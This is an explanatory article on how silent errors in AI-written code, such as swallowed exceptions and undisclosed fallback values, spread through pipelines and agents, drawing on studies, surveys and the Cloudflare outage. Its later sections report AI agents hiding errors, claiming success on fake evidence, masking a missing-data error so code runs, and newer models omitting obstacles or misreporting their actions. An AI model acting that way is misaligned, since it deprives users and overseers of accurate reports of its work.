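# How silent errors in AI-generated code spread through automated pipelines and AI agents

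## How AI-generated code comes to drive automated decisions

AI-generated code is code that a language model writes in response to a request, usually one in ordinary language. Businesses use it to load data, to build mathematical models for planning purchases and deliveries, and to give other AI systems tools. Much of it runs unattended, and one program often acts on another's output before any person has looked at either. If an error stops the program, somebody usually notices. But an error may instead produce a wrong but plausible value, which later programs use like any other. This is a silent failure, loosely defined as one after which the system keeps running and gives no usable sign that anything went wrong.

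### How a function reports success or failure

Programs consist largely of functions. A function is a named piece of code that takes inputs, does a job and returns a value to the code that called it, known as the caller. For example, a function that converts pounds to kilograms takes one number and returns another. When a function succeeds, the caller receives the value and continues running.

Programs need a different channel to report failure, and in Python, as in many other programming languages, that channel is the exception. OpenMV's *Handling errors*, part of a manual for programmable cameras, describes an exception as a named, structured way to report that something went wrong. A function that raises an exception stops at that point and returns no value. Python then looks for a handler, a block of code the programmer wrote for that kind of error, first in the function itself, then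 in its caller, then in the caller's caller, and so on. If it finds none, the program halts with an error message. If it finds one, the handler runs and, as O'Reilly's *Exception Propagation* explains, the program continues with the statement after the block of code that the handler protects.

The effect of an error therefore depends on what the programmer puts in the handler. The handler can retry the operation, log the error and raise it again so that the caller has to deal with it, or substitute a value and let the program continue. The example in the OpenMV manual substitutes a value. It converts typed text into a whole number and, if the conversion fails, sets the number to 0. This is harmless in many small programs, but the program can no longer distinguish an input of "0" from an input of "ten".

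Python's own guidance generally discourages the habit. *Errors and Exceptions*, a chapter of the official tutorial, advises programmers to handle specific kinds of exception and let unexpected ones pass to the caller. The design maxims that come with Python include "Errors should never pass silently", followed by "Unless explicitly silenced". Silencing an error can be useful, for example to let a newspaper's front page load when its weather box fails. It is less suitable when the error affects a number that other programs will use in calculations. *Handling Exceptions*, another Python tutorial, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical function that returns an unusable file instead of raising an exception. The program would fail later, somewhere else, and the programmer would have to work back to the cause.

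### A tariff lookup that returns zero

An import tariff is a tax on goods that cross a border, usually a percentage of their price. The following Python function looks one up:

```python
def tariff_rate(product_code, country):
    try:
        table = load_tariff_table(country)
        return table[product_code]
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

Inside the `try` block, the function loads a country's tariff table and returns the entry for the product. If almost any kind of error occurs there, the `except Exception` handler catches it and returns 0. This is a swallowed exception, an error signal that code catches and discards, so it never reaches the caller. The 0 is a fallback value, a substitute that the function returns when it can't obtain the real one.

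Many goods enter duty-free, so 0 can be a correct result. But the function also returns 0 when the server that holds the table is down, or when customs officials have renumbered the product and the old code no longer appears. If the programmer had misspelt `load_tariff_table`, Python would raise an exception for the unknown name, the handler would catch it, and the function would return 0 for every product in every country until somebody questioned the result.

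Returning 0 also hides the failed lookup, because Python can multiply a price by 0 without raising an exception. If the last line had returned `None`, Python's marker for a missing value, multiplying the price by it would have raised an exception. The simplest fix is to delete the `try` and the handler, so that a failed lookup stops the calculation.

### From the lookup to the purchase order

Suppose that an importer of garden pumps calls this function every night, once for each of its suppliers. The call forms part of a pipeline, a series of programs in which the output of each becomes the input of the next. A supermarket's overnight restocking run is an everyday case: one program collects the day's sales from the tills, another subtracts them from the stock count, and another writes the order for the morning lorry. In the importer's pipeline, the program after the lookup builds a cost table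 with a row for each supplier:

landed cost = price × (1 + tariff rate) + freight

When the lookup fails for one supplier, the rate is 0, so the total leaves out the duty and is too low. The row still has a price, a freight charge and a total, with no blank cell or error code.

The table next goes to an optimiser, a program that searches many options for the one that best meets a stated objective within given constraints. A parcel van's route planner, for example, looks for the shortest driving time and may also have to meet a promised delivery hour at each address. The importer's optimiser looks for the cheapest way to divide an order among the suppliers without exceeding what each factory can produce. It uses the cost table without checking it, so the supplier whose tariff went missing appears cheaper than it is, perhaps by enough to win the order.

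The plan then goes to a purchasing agent. An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps by calling tools and reading their results. For example, an agent asked to book a train searches the timetable, reads the list of trains, picks one and calls a booking function. The model only produces text, so the ordinary code around it, called the harness, runs the tool calls and passes back the results. In the train example, the harness sends the query to the timetable service and adds the reply to the text that the model reads next. The importer's agent receives the optimiser's plan in the same way, confirms that the supplier has the pumps in stock, and places the order.

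The cost-table program, the optimiser and the purchasing agent are all downstream of the lookup, meaning that each takes another component's output as its input. All three can work as designed and still produce the wrong order. Information about the lookup's failure was available only while the handler was running, and the handler discarded it. A careful agent could look up the tariff again before buying, but the plan gives it no reason to, and if it uses the same function, it will probably get the same 0.

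### Where generated code enters the chain

People wrote handlers like this one long before language models did. The first thing AI changes is how such a function gets into the chain and who reads it on the way.

In the most familiar route, a developer asks an AI tool for a function and submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change to the company's shared code. A colleague reviews and merges it, and the function then runs every night. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes a fallback value that turned up in this kind of work. Doernenburg was adding a feature to a Mac application that fetches information from a server, either with an access token (a string that works like a password) or without one. The AI assistant had written functions that wrongly required a token, so the compiler, the program that checks and translates the code, rejected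 later code in which the token might be absent. Doernenburg pasted the error message back to the assistant, which fixed it by supplying an empty string whenever there was no token. The error went away and the program worked, but the proper repair was to mark the token as optional, which takes a single question mark in each function's declaration.

Doernenburg calls the episode an anecdote, and the fix made the code less clear but did not harm any result. Still, it resembles the tariff function in that a permitted value replaces a missing one. The check that had exposed the mistake no longer flags it, and it took an experienced developer to spot the problem.

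Code can also enter the chain without review when an agent writes it and runs it immediately. *When AI builds itself*, an account of AI development by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes how this became possible. People using early chatbots copied short snippets into their own editors. Later agents wrote and edited whole files, and agents can now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. At the importer, a manager might ask an agent which supplier is cheapest this month. The agent writes a short script that includes a tariff lookup, runs it, reads the output and replies. Nobody reviews the script because nobody plans to keep it. A swallowed exception is especially harmful here because agents rely heavily on error messages to correct their own work. If the lookup had failed with an error, the harness would normally have passed the message back, and the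 agent could have tried something else. With the handler in place, the agent receives a list of costs that shows no sign of the failure.

The third route is through the harness. A developer or an agent can register `tariff_rate` as a tool that other agents may call. Those agents typically see the tool's name, a short description, a list of its inputs and the value each call returns, but not the six lines of code. A script that an agent runs once can make one answer wrong, whereas a tool can return the same wrong 0 to every agent that calls it for as long as it stays registered. The routes can also combine. A function that people reviewed and merged may later become an agent's tool, with callers its reviewer did not anticipate.

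### How much code AI writes, and how closely people read it

Models now write most of the code at the AI laboratories. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), reported in *Cloud Next '26* that 75% of the company's new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines it merged into production as of May 2026. In a stock-market filing, the company put Claude's share of contributions in September at more than 90%, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

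The two Anthropic figures may not count the same thing. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the filing does not define "contribution" or specify how much generated code reaches production without human edits. Anthropic's leaders had already been quoting 90% or more for a count that includes scripts and experimental code, which is closer to the kind of code an agent writes and runs immediately.

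Other companies are probably some way behind, though estimates of how far vary. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* reports that developers at more than 500 organisations estimated, on average, that about 30% of their merged code was AI-generated in the first quarter of 2026. DX is a vendor in the field. Managers gave higher estimates in New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026), where 67% of respondents said that AI generates or significantly reworks between 51% and 75% of their organisation's weekly code. That range includes code that people wrote first and AI then reworked.

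In the same survey, 62% of respondents said their teams often trust AI-generated code enough to ship it without checking it line by line. Hanover Research surveyed 200 technology managers and executives in the United States. New Relic, which paid for the survey, sells software for monitoring running programs, so it has an interest in the finding that review misses problems. The 62% is a share of respondents, so it doesn't show how much code shipped without line-by-line review.

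*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a later survey in which 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. The publisher LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, with sponsorship from CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. This appears to contradict the earlier result, but the two are easier to reconcile given what the reviews involve. In the LeadDev survey, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. The tariff function would pass either kind of review, because its name makes its intent obvious and it runs and returns the right rate on any day when the table loads.

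The volume of code makes closer review harder. Two-thirds of the LeadDev respondents said that pull requests have grown, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Anthropic also describes human review as a bottleneck, and now uses Claude to review proposed changes automatically before they merge. The company tested this reviewer retrospectively and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents before they reached production.

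## What counts as a silent failure

A failure is silent when a component does not deliver what its caller had a right to expect, the system keeps running afterwards, and the people or programs that rely on the output receive no sign of the failure that they can act on. Most hard cases involve the last condition, because a system can produce a sign of failure that is useless to those who receive it.

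*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) applies a similar test to a personal-assistant agent in daily use. It documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in which something had failed while every automated indicator stayed green. In each, an error signal never reached a human in a form they could act on. This test considers only humans, but the next reader in a pipeline is often a program, so it helps to apply the test to each reader separately. If a nightly job crashes and leaves yesterday's cost table in place, the engineer on call gets an error message, but the optimiser reads the old table with no sign that it is out of date.

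### Swallowed exceptions, undisclosed fallbacks and failure truthfulness

A swallowed exception occurs inside the code, while an undisclosed fallback is a fallback value in the output that isn't marked as one. The `tariff_rate` function contains both, but each can occur alone. A handler around a save operation can swallow an exception without returning a value. In Python, `table.get(product_code, 0)` returns 0 for any product missing from the table without raising an exception, so a search for careless handlers would not find this fallback.

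*AIRA* (Parris, 2026), a study of AI-generated code, coined the term "failure truthfulness" for the property of a whole system whose outputs accurately show whether it succeeded or failed, without suppression or ambiguity. This property differs from correctness. The tariff function is correct whenever the table loads, but it lacks failure truthfulness because its output looks no different when the table fails to load.

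### Crashes, logic bugs, hallucinations and gray failure

A crash is usually the opposite of a silent failure, since the program stops and the caller gets no value. Logic bugs are harder to separate because they overlap with silent failures. "Logic bug" describes a cause, a mistake in the instructions such as adding the freight charge twice, while "silent failure" describes how the effect appears. A logic bug may crash the program, print a negative price that anyone would question, or produce a believable wrong total, and only the last of these is silent. The repair also differs from that for a swallowed exception, where the program has already detected the problem and the programmer only has to stop discarding the signal. A silent logic bug produces no signal, so somebody has to build a check that compares the result with something else.

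Some papers use "silent failure" for wrong code in general. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 bug-fixing tasks, five times each, and counted a "silent semantic failure" when a model submitted a patch on all five runs of a task and none passed the project's tests. GPT-5 did this on 19 tasks. Running the tests exposed every one of these patches, so the failures were silent only to someone who checked just whether a patch had been submitted. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses "silent failure" for security weaknesses in generated code that passes its tests, most often a dangerous function call that the agent left in place. Both uses are reasonable, but neither measures how often code detects an error and hides it.

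A language model hallucinates when it produces claims that its sources do not support. An agent that reads a rate of 0 from a tool and repeats it has not hallucinated. But a silent failure can lead to hallucination. In one of Wu's incidents, a logging bug put an error page into a cache that a model later read. The model wrote an analysis of an invented crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible" and blames the system that fed the model polluted text, since the model processed that text as it would any other.

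Cloud engineers call a related problem a gray failure. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), which draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud, defines it as a state in which at least one application observes that the system it uses is unhealthy, while the system's own health monitor observes that it is healthy. In one type of incident, virtual machines lost their network connections, but a program on the host computer kept forwarding their "heartbeats", regular signals that a machine is alive. The management software therefore detected no problem and did not start recovery until a user complained.

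The definition compares what the application and the observer detect, which gives four combinations. When both detect a fault, as in a crash, recovery can begin. When only the observer detects one, there is time to act before users suffer. When only the application detects one, it is a gray failure. When neither does, Huang and colleagues count it as no failure, or at most a minor latent one. The tariff lookup falls in this last group, because the cost-table program receives a normal number and the monitoring shows that the job finished on time. Unlike users of a system with a gray failure, the importer doesn't know that anything is wrong, and would have to compare the rate with the official tariff to find out.

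*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern in agents: in all its cases, the failing component reported that it was working, and a wrong output at a later step or an outside audit revealed the failure. The tariff function can fail silently in a single call, which contradicts the paper's claim that silent failures always build up from small deviations over several steps.

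### Five hard cases

Silent failure and a lack of failure truthfulness usually go together, but variations on the tariff lookup can separate them.

| Case | Silent failure? | Failure truthfulness? |
|---|---|---|
| A fallback marked as a fallback | No, if the mark reaches the reader | Yes |
| An error logged where nobody reads | Yes | No, if the caller still gets a normal result |
| A number in the wrong unit, with no exception | Yes | Yes, on a strict reading |
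| A true zero that looks like a missing value | No | No |
| A false "ok" beside a value that happens to be right | Yes, though harmless this time | No |

If the function returns 0 with a note that the tariff table was unavailable, the lookup has still failed, but the caller can detect the failure. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, makes the same distinction. When a necessary tool fails, an agent gets credit for clearly labelling the parts of its output that it could not verify, but not for working around the failure and presenting the result as complete. Later steps in the pipeline also have to keep the note. If the cost-table program copies the number and drops the note, the pipeline as a whole lacks failure truthfulness, even though the lookup has it.

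Logging is a weaker form of disclosure. One component in Wu's system could not find a file it needed and ran without its usual filter for five days. It logged the fallback, but nobody read the entry. In Parris's code example, a function fails to save some data, logs a warning and returns the status "ok". Enterprise Craftsmanship's *Fail Fast principle* uses the label "fail-silently" for any handler that catches every exception and only logs it. That is slightly too broad, because a failure is not silent for an engineer if the log entry pages them within a minute. It is still silent for a program that has received an ordinary-looking value.

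A wrong unit can cause a silent failure even without an exception handler. Suppose that one country's table lists a 5% tariff as 0.05, and the loading code, written for percentages, divides it by 100. The duty on a $100 pump drops from $5 to 5 cents. The result is still a number, as the next program requires, and nothing raises an exception. The price error at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, was of this kind. Such errors meet all three conditions for a silent failure. But *AIRA* defines failure truthfulness by comparing a system's outputs with its internal state. On a strict reading, the loading code has failure truthfulness, because its internal state recorded no failure to disclose.

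*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar fault in a commercial people-search service. A search for vice presidents at companies in the 51 to 200 size range returned 28,417 results when the researchers wrote the range as "51,200", the format the service expects. When they wrote "51-200", the server ignored the filter, reported success and returned 160,884 results, the same number as with no size filter.

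The same service uses "vp" for vice president, so a search for "vice_president" returned 0 results with the status code for success. A true zero, from a valid search that matched nobody, would have looked identical. yegor256 (2015) describes the equivalent in ordinary code, where a function that measures a file may return zero because the file is empty or because it doesn't exist. When `tariff_rate` returns 0 for a duty-free product, the answer is correct and nothing has failed. The fault is in the design, which gives two different states the same output. Rejecting every zero wouldn't solve the problem, because the program would also discard the correct rates for duty-free goods.

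Agents handle this ambiguity badly. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on tasks where it can arise, and 94 runs ended with no results. In 11 of those runs, the agent tried another search term before answering, but none of these attempts found any. In 41% of the 94, the agent wrongly told the user that there was nothing to find.

In the last case, the returned value is correct by chance. The tariff table is down, and the function returns 0 with the status "ok" for a product that happens to be duty-free. The cost table is right, and a test that compares the value with the official tariff would pass. This is still a silent failure because the lookup failed and the "ok" is false. The same code will return 0 and "ok" for the next product, which may carry a tariff of 25%.

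### The argument for stopping at once

*Fail Fast* (Shore, 2004) argues that a program should fail immediately and visibly when a problem occurs. The argument rests on four premises, some stronger than others.

One criterion for a silent failure is that an error leaves the program without something its later steps depend on. A missing tariff rate in a cost calculation meets this criterion, but a missing weather box on a newspaper's front page meets it less clearly.

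An error also takes less time to repair when it appears close to its cause. Shore imagines a web system that reads its maximum number of connections from a configuration file. Somebody has mistyped the setting's name in the file. If the code substitutes a default of 10, everything looks fine until customers encounter slowdowns that could take days to explain. If the code raises an exception that names the missing setting and the file, the repair takes 30 seconds. These times are illustrative, but most programmers will recognise the difference.

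The argument also assumes that continuing does more harm than stopping. Coding Horror's *What's Worse Than Crashing?* includes losing data, corrupting data, and crashing long after the original bug in its list of outcomes worse than a crash. Finally, the argument assumes that people fix a fault when it causes a visible stop, so fewer faults reach customers.

The argument depends most on the premise about harm, which is also the least general because it depends on what users lose when the program stops. Shore concedes that "a crash is never appropriate" once customers are using the software, and recommends a single handler at the top of the program that reports the error, pages an administrator and moves on to the next transaction. For the importer, this would mean skipping one supplier's row and costing the rest. Even that can distort the order. If the missing supplier is the cheapest, the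 optimiser will pick a more expensive one unless the table is marked as incomplete.

### What stopping cost Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. On 18 November 2025 it had its worst outage since 2019. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), the outage began when a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows. The query's output went into a file of "features", the traits of a request that a machine-learning model uses to predict whether the request came from a bot. The software that routes traffic normally used about 60 features and had a limit of 200, which the new file exceeded.

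The newer version of that software handled the resulting error with `unwrap()`, a Rust function that returns a result if an operation succeeded and halts the program if it failed. The software halted, and visitors to Cloudflare's customers saw error pages. An automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first customer errors, which is consistent with the argument for stopping. Finding the cause took much longer. The error message showed only that `unwrap()` had received an error value. The errors also came and went at first because the system sent out good and bad files in turn, and the engineers suspected an attack. They took about two hours to become confident that the file was the cause. Core traffic was largely flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the outage began. Shore's advice to name the missing item and the file in the error message applies here.

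An older version of the software received the same file and raised no errors, but gave every request a bot score of 0. Computed scores run from 1, almost certainly a bot, to 99, almost certainly a person, and Cloudflare's *Bot scores* defines 0 as "not computed". Before the outage, Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* suggested a rule that blocked any request scoring below 30, unless it came from a known good bot. A website with that rule would have turned real visitors away, because 0 is below 30. According to the post-mortem, customers who blocked bots would have seen large numbers of false positives. Customers whose rules did not use the score saw no effect.

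So the same fault occurred under both policies on the same day, and continuing did less damage overall. For that reason, Cloudflare's engineers switched two affected services to the older software during the outage. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan that followed, concluded that the software should have used validated default settings, or at least let traffic pass "with a passable classification". By May 2026, Cloudflare's policy was to use the last configuration known to work and, if there was none, to decide case by case whether to run with reduced function or stop.

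The outage is weaker evidence against stopping than it first appears. The bad file reached the whole network within minutes, so the software stopped almost everywhere. Cloudflare now releases such changes gradually, so a bad file would halt only a small share of machines and give an early warning with little disruption. A web page is also nearly as useful without a bot score, whereas a landed cost without its tariff is wrong. The importer could still fall back on the last known good value, since yesterday's tariff is a better guess than 0.

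### Continuing with the degradation disclosed

Disclosing a failure can keep the system running while making the failure visible, but its effect depends largely on what the reader of the output does with the disclosure. For example, a bot score of 0 has a documented meaning, but rules that compared it with 30 would still have blocked people.

A program needs a marker that cannot be confused with an ordinary value, such as Python's `None`. If the marker is a number, the rules that process it have to exclude it explicitly. Cloudflare now suggests rules that match a score of exactly 1 or a score above 1, so a 0 triggers neither. Somebody also has to decide in advance what the program will do when it encounters the marker. An optimiser cannot use a note saying that a cost is uncertain, so its programmer has to turn the note into arithmetic, perhaps by dropping the supplier or by assuming the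 highest plausible tariff. These choices may produce different orders.

Agents can read such a note, but often give it too little weight. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song et al., 2026) tested 14 models by altering the results that their tools returned. When web search results contained a plausible false value, the agents put it in their final answers 68% of the time. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, did so about half the time on a smaller set of questions. Labelling a result as low-reliability reduced the rate for every model it was tested on, but only partly. Telling agents to verify results worked better. Some models questioned a result in their written reasoning, and even stated the correct value, then gave the user the false one without a warning. A note that a particular lookup failed is more specific than a reliability label, so it might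 have more effect.

Models can also mishandle specific error notices. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that models responded differently to the same error feedback depending on where it appeared in the conversation. When a temporary error stayed inside the tool's result, five of six mid-sized models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, although repeating it was the right response. On one benchmark, restating errors in a new message with a sentence of guidance raised the success rate after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on another, which mixed visible failures with silent corruption. All the models tested were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may respond differently.

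Telling a person about a failure can also be inadequate. Most of the agents' answers in *SilentProbe* included some hedge, but Li and colleagues point out that a hedge passes the problem to a user who knows less than the agent did. A warning that "these costs may be incomplete" doesn't tell a purchasing manager what to check, whereas "the tariff lookup failed for this supplier, so the total excludes duty" does. The person who reads the output often can't repair the fault. If the pipeline adds the same warning every night and the orders still go out, the tariff table may stay broken for months, which is why Shore's handler pages an administrator as well as continuing.

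For the importer, adequate disclosure would mean leaving the total blank, recording the failed lookup beside it, and alerting whoever maintains the tariff table. The optimiser would also need a rule for rows without a total. If it has none, the run should stop before the optimiser starts. Stopping is workable here because an order for garden pumps, unlike a request for a web page, can usually wait until morning.

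## Whether AI-written code hides its failures more often

Language models learned to program largely from code that people wrote, so they would be expected to reproduce some careless error handling. Establishing whether AI hides errors more often than people do requires comparable samples of both kinds of code and a consistent way to count hidden errors. *AIRA*, the study that coined "failure truthfulness", offers the most direct comparison. It found more swallowed exceptions in AI-written files than in human-written ones, but about as many scattered fallback values in both.

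### The AIRA comparison

AIRA is also the name of a scanner Parris built, which reads source code without running it and flags whatever matches its rules. Parris organised the rules into 15 checks, 13 of which the scanner applies automatically. A human reviewer applies the other two. The table describes each check and, where Parris published it, gives the number of failures in the main comparison.

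| Check | What it flags | AI-written files | Human files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success integrity | Reporting success after a critical step failed | – | – |
| Audit integrity | Losing audit records without any sign | – | – |
| Broad exception suppression | Catching exceptions and discarding them | 263 | 185 |
| Distributed fallback | Fallback values scattered through the code | 33 | 35 |
| Bypass paths | Settings that switch off safeguards | – | – |
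| Ambiguous returns | An empty value that could mean "none" or "failed" | 30 | 32 |
| Parallel logic drift | Two routes to one result that behave differently | Human review | Human review |
| Unsupervised background tasks | Background work that nothing monitors | 80 | 96 |
| Environment-dependent safety | Weaker safety rules in test versions of a system | 23 | 13 |
| Startup integrity | Starting up despite a failed initialisation | – | – |
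| Deterministic reasoning drift | Decisions that can vary from run to run | – | – |
| Source-to-output lineage | Outputs with no traceable origin | Human review | Human review |
| Confidence misrepresentation | Degraded output with no warning attached | 43 | 45 |
| Test coverage asymmetry | Fewer tests of failure than of success | – | – |
| Retry drift | Repeating a write with no guard against duplicates | – | – |

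The AI-written files came from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five coding agents, including OpenAI Codex and Claude Code. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) gives its size as 932,791 pull requests. For the human group, Parris gathered 1,636 files from GitHub pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, then selected those that matched the AI-written files in language and length. This left 955 files in each group.

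The scanner also grades its findings by severity. High severity means the code clearly seems to conceal a failure, and medium means a risky ambiguity. The AI-written files had 415 high-severity findings (0.435 per file), 1.80 times the 231 (0.242 per file) in the human-written files. The gap was much smaller for medium-severity findings, with 716 in the AI-written files and 617 in the human-written ones. Low-severity counts were nearly equal, at 65 and 66.

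All three programming languages in the comparison showed a gap in the same direction. An earlier pilot, with 300 files on each side, had given a less consistent picture. These are the high-severity findings per file in both studies:

| Language | Pilot, AI | Pilot, human | Main study, AI | Main study, human | Main study, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.682 | 0.367 | 1.86 |
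| Python | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.293 | 0.129 | 2.27 |
| TypeScript | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.319 | 0.224 | 1.42 |
| All three | 0.267 | 0.203 | 0.435 | 0.242 | 1.80 |

In the pilot, a single human-written TypeScript file produced 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in its group. Without that file, the human rate drops from 0.32 to 0.10, below the AI rate. For Python, the AI and human rates were on par in the pilot but had the widest gap of any language in the main study, while the JavaScript ratio fell from 3.18 to 1.86. Because the results for individual languages changed this much, the overall direction is more believable than the figure for any one language.

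The results by check narrow the claim further. The gap was largest on exception suppression, where AI-written files did worse, and `tariff_rate` would fail that check. The other half of its fault, the undisclosed 0, falls under the checks on fallbacks, ambiguous returns and missing warnings, where AI-written and human files were nearly level. Human files did worse on background tasks. Parris argues, reasonably, that this mixed pattern is evidence against the scanner being biased toward flagging AI-written code.

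However, the ratio of 263 failures to 185 is only 1.42, so part of the larger gap in high-severity findings must come from other checks, repeated hits in the same file, or more severe grades within the exception check. Several of the checks without published counts produced only high-severity findings when Parris used them elsewhere. One of these covers false reports of success, which are hidden failures. Others cover decisions that vary between runs and writes that might happen twice, which need not hide anything. The 1.80 ratio therefore covers several kinds of high-severity findings, and the ratio for hidden errors alone could be lower or higher.

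### How far the AIRA result can be trusted

A finding means that code matched one of the scanner's rules, and nobody has confirmed that every match is a defect. The scanner would probably flag the error handler around a newspaper's weather box just as it would the one around the tariff lookup. Parris says severity grades are approximate and a person should always review the findings, but does not report what share a reviewer would uphold.

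Sorting code into AI-written and human-written sets is also imperfect. Some developers use AI without leaving a trace, so the human set may contain AI-written code. A file from an agent's pull request may contain older code that people wrote. Both errors make the two sets more alike, so they would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one.

The gap between AI-written and human code could come from differences in the kind of software, because Parris matched the files on language and length but not on purpose or framework. If agents write more of the code that calls outside services, they will write more exception handlers and have more chances to swallow an exception. The AI-written files also came from only 135 code repositories, about seven files each, while the human files came from 279, with no more than four from any one. A few AI-heavy projects with poor error handling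 could therefore raise the AI rate. Parris gives no margin of error for the 1.80 figure.

Parris noticed the pattern in a company's AI-assisted systems, then designed the checks around a theory of its cause. A scan of six of those systems produced 4,120 findings in 1,643 files but included no human-written code for comparison. The main study is better evidence because it applies the same fixed rules to AI-written and human-written code. The scanner is open source, so an independent group could repeat the comparison and have programmers check a sample of the findings.

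In a much smaller comparison, Parris also asked a language model, MiniMax-M2, to apply the same checks to some of the company's code. On three files that fitted whole into the prompt, the scanner recorded 22 failed checks, and the model marked 17 of them as passes. Parris concludes that models overlook hidden failures when reviewing code, just as they produce them when writing it. However, the scanner may have flagged harmless code, and the paper includes no independent judgement of which result was correct. If Parris is right, AI reviewers may be a weak safeguard, but three files and one model are thin evidence.

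### Other studies of AI-written code

A widely quoted figure from CodeRabbit, an AI code review company, seems at first to confirm AIRA. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compared 320 pull requests that showed signs of AI co-authorship with 150 that did not, and found that gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in the first group. CodeRabbit defines these gaps as missing checks for empty values, missing early exits and incomplete exception logic.

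Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?* (2026), an article that CodeRabbit sponsored, reverses this figure, stating that AI-generated pull requests were almost twice as likely to check for errors. This is probably a mistake, since Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* agrees with the original report that gaps in error checking nearly doubled. The sponsored article also describes the sample as 470 repositories, while the original report counts 470 pull requests.

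Even in its original form, the figure measures something different from AIRA's. A program that doesn't check for an empty value will often crash visibly when it receives one. The same function can have both the problem AIRA found, catching errors too often, and the one CodeRabbit found, checking for them too rarely. For example, `tariff_rate` never checks whether the table lists the product, and its handler then hides the resulting exception. CodeRabbit sells a product to address the problems it counted, and it acknowledges that it could not confirm who wrote each pull request.

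Academic studies of pull requests are larger but mostly measure other properties. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared the complexity of changes in 2,275 merged agent pull requests and as many matched human ones. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) covered 33,596 agent pull requests and 6,618 human ones. When developers later removed a function or other named element, the median time to removal was 3 days if an agent had introduced it and 34 days if a person had.

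Later corrections are an incomplete record of errors in code, because developers correct only what somebody has noticed. A swallowed exception that nobody discovers leaves the code looking sound. In *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), Rahman and Shihab found that developers modify agent-written code less often than human-written code, but that a larger share of those modifications are corrections. This suggests more faults per change, but it does not show how many were silent.

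*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) compared Python solutions to set problems and found fewer bugs overall in the models' code, though on competition-level problems the models sometimes introduced structural faults that the human solutions lacked. This is evidence against a general claim that AI writes worse code, but it is weaker evidence about error handling, because a self-contained exercise usually doesn't depend on an external service, such as a tariff server, that can go down.

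*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) is the best catalogue of incidents involving agents at work. It searched 16,586 GitHub problem reports about coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures, 326 of which it rated high or critical in severity. Agents that could not finish a task often suppressed errors or claimed success without support. One agent, asked to set up cloud services for a small dataset, chose an enterprise-grade database and duplicated other services without any warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill, when the right setup would have cost about $30. Because people file such reports when something has gone wrong, the collection shows that these failures happen but not how often, and it includes no comparison with human programmers.

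*Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that agents working through a command line claimed a result or completion on the basis of fake evidence in 26% of failed runs. This rate measures what agents tell their users, which is separate from whether their code hides failures. An agent can misreport code that exposes its errors, or accurately describe a function that swallows exceptions.

### A missing column, and newer models

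A controlled test can avoid the problem of attribution, because the experimenter knows which model wrote the code. Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds risk models for lenders, described one in *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse* (IEEE Spectrum, January 2026). Twiss wrote a short Python program to load a table and add 1 to a column called `index_value`. The table had no such column, so the program stopped with an error. Twiss sent the error to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for corrected code with no commentary.

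No change to the code could supply the missing data, so a useful reply would point this out or help find the cause. GPT-4 did so in nearly every trial, for example by adding an error message for when the column was missing. GPT-4.1 printed the names of the existing columns in nine of ten trials. GPT-5 instead added 1 to the row numbers, which every such table has. The program then ran without an error and filled the new column with numbers unrelated to the request.

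This is a silent failure without a swallowed exception, so AIRA's exception check would not find it. However, the test is small and uses a single fault. The instruction to leave out commentary also removed the easiest way to disclose the problem, although the older models disclosed it in other ways. GPT-5 may have misinterpreted `index_value` as the name for the row number, in which case its wrong answer came from misunderstanding the question.

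Neither Twiss's test nor AIRA covers the models of late 2026, since the pull requests in AIDev were collected in 2025. OpenAI's disclosures about its newer models concern how they report their work, not whether their code swallows more exceptions. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes both as more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from their reports. OpenAI had already cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model misreported which actions it had taken, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. So greater ability has not removed the tendency to leave out bad news, at least in OpenAI's models.

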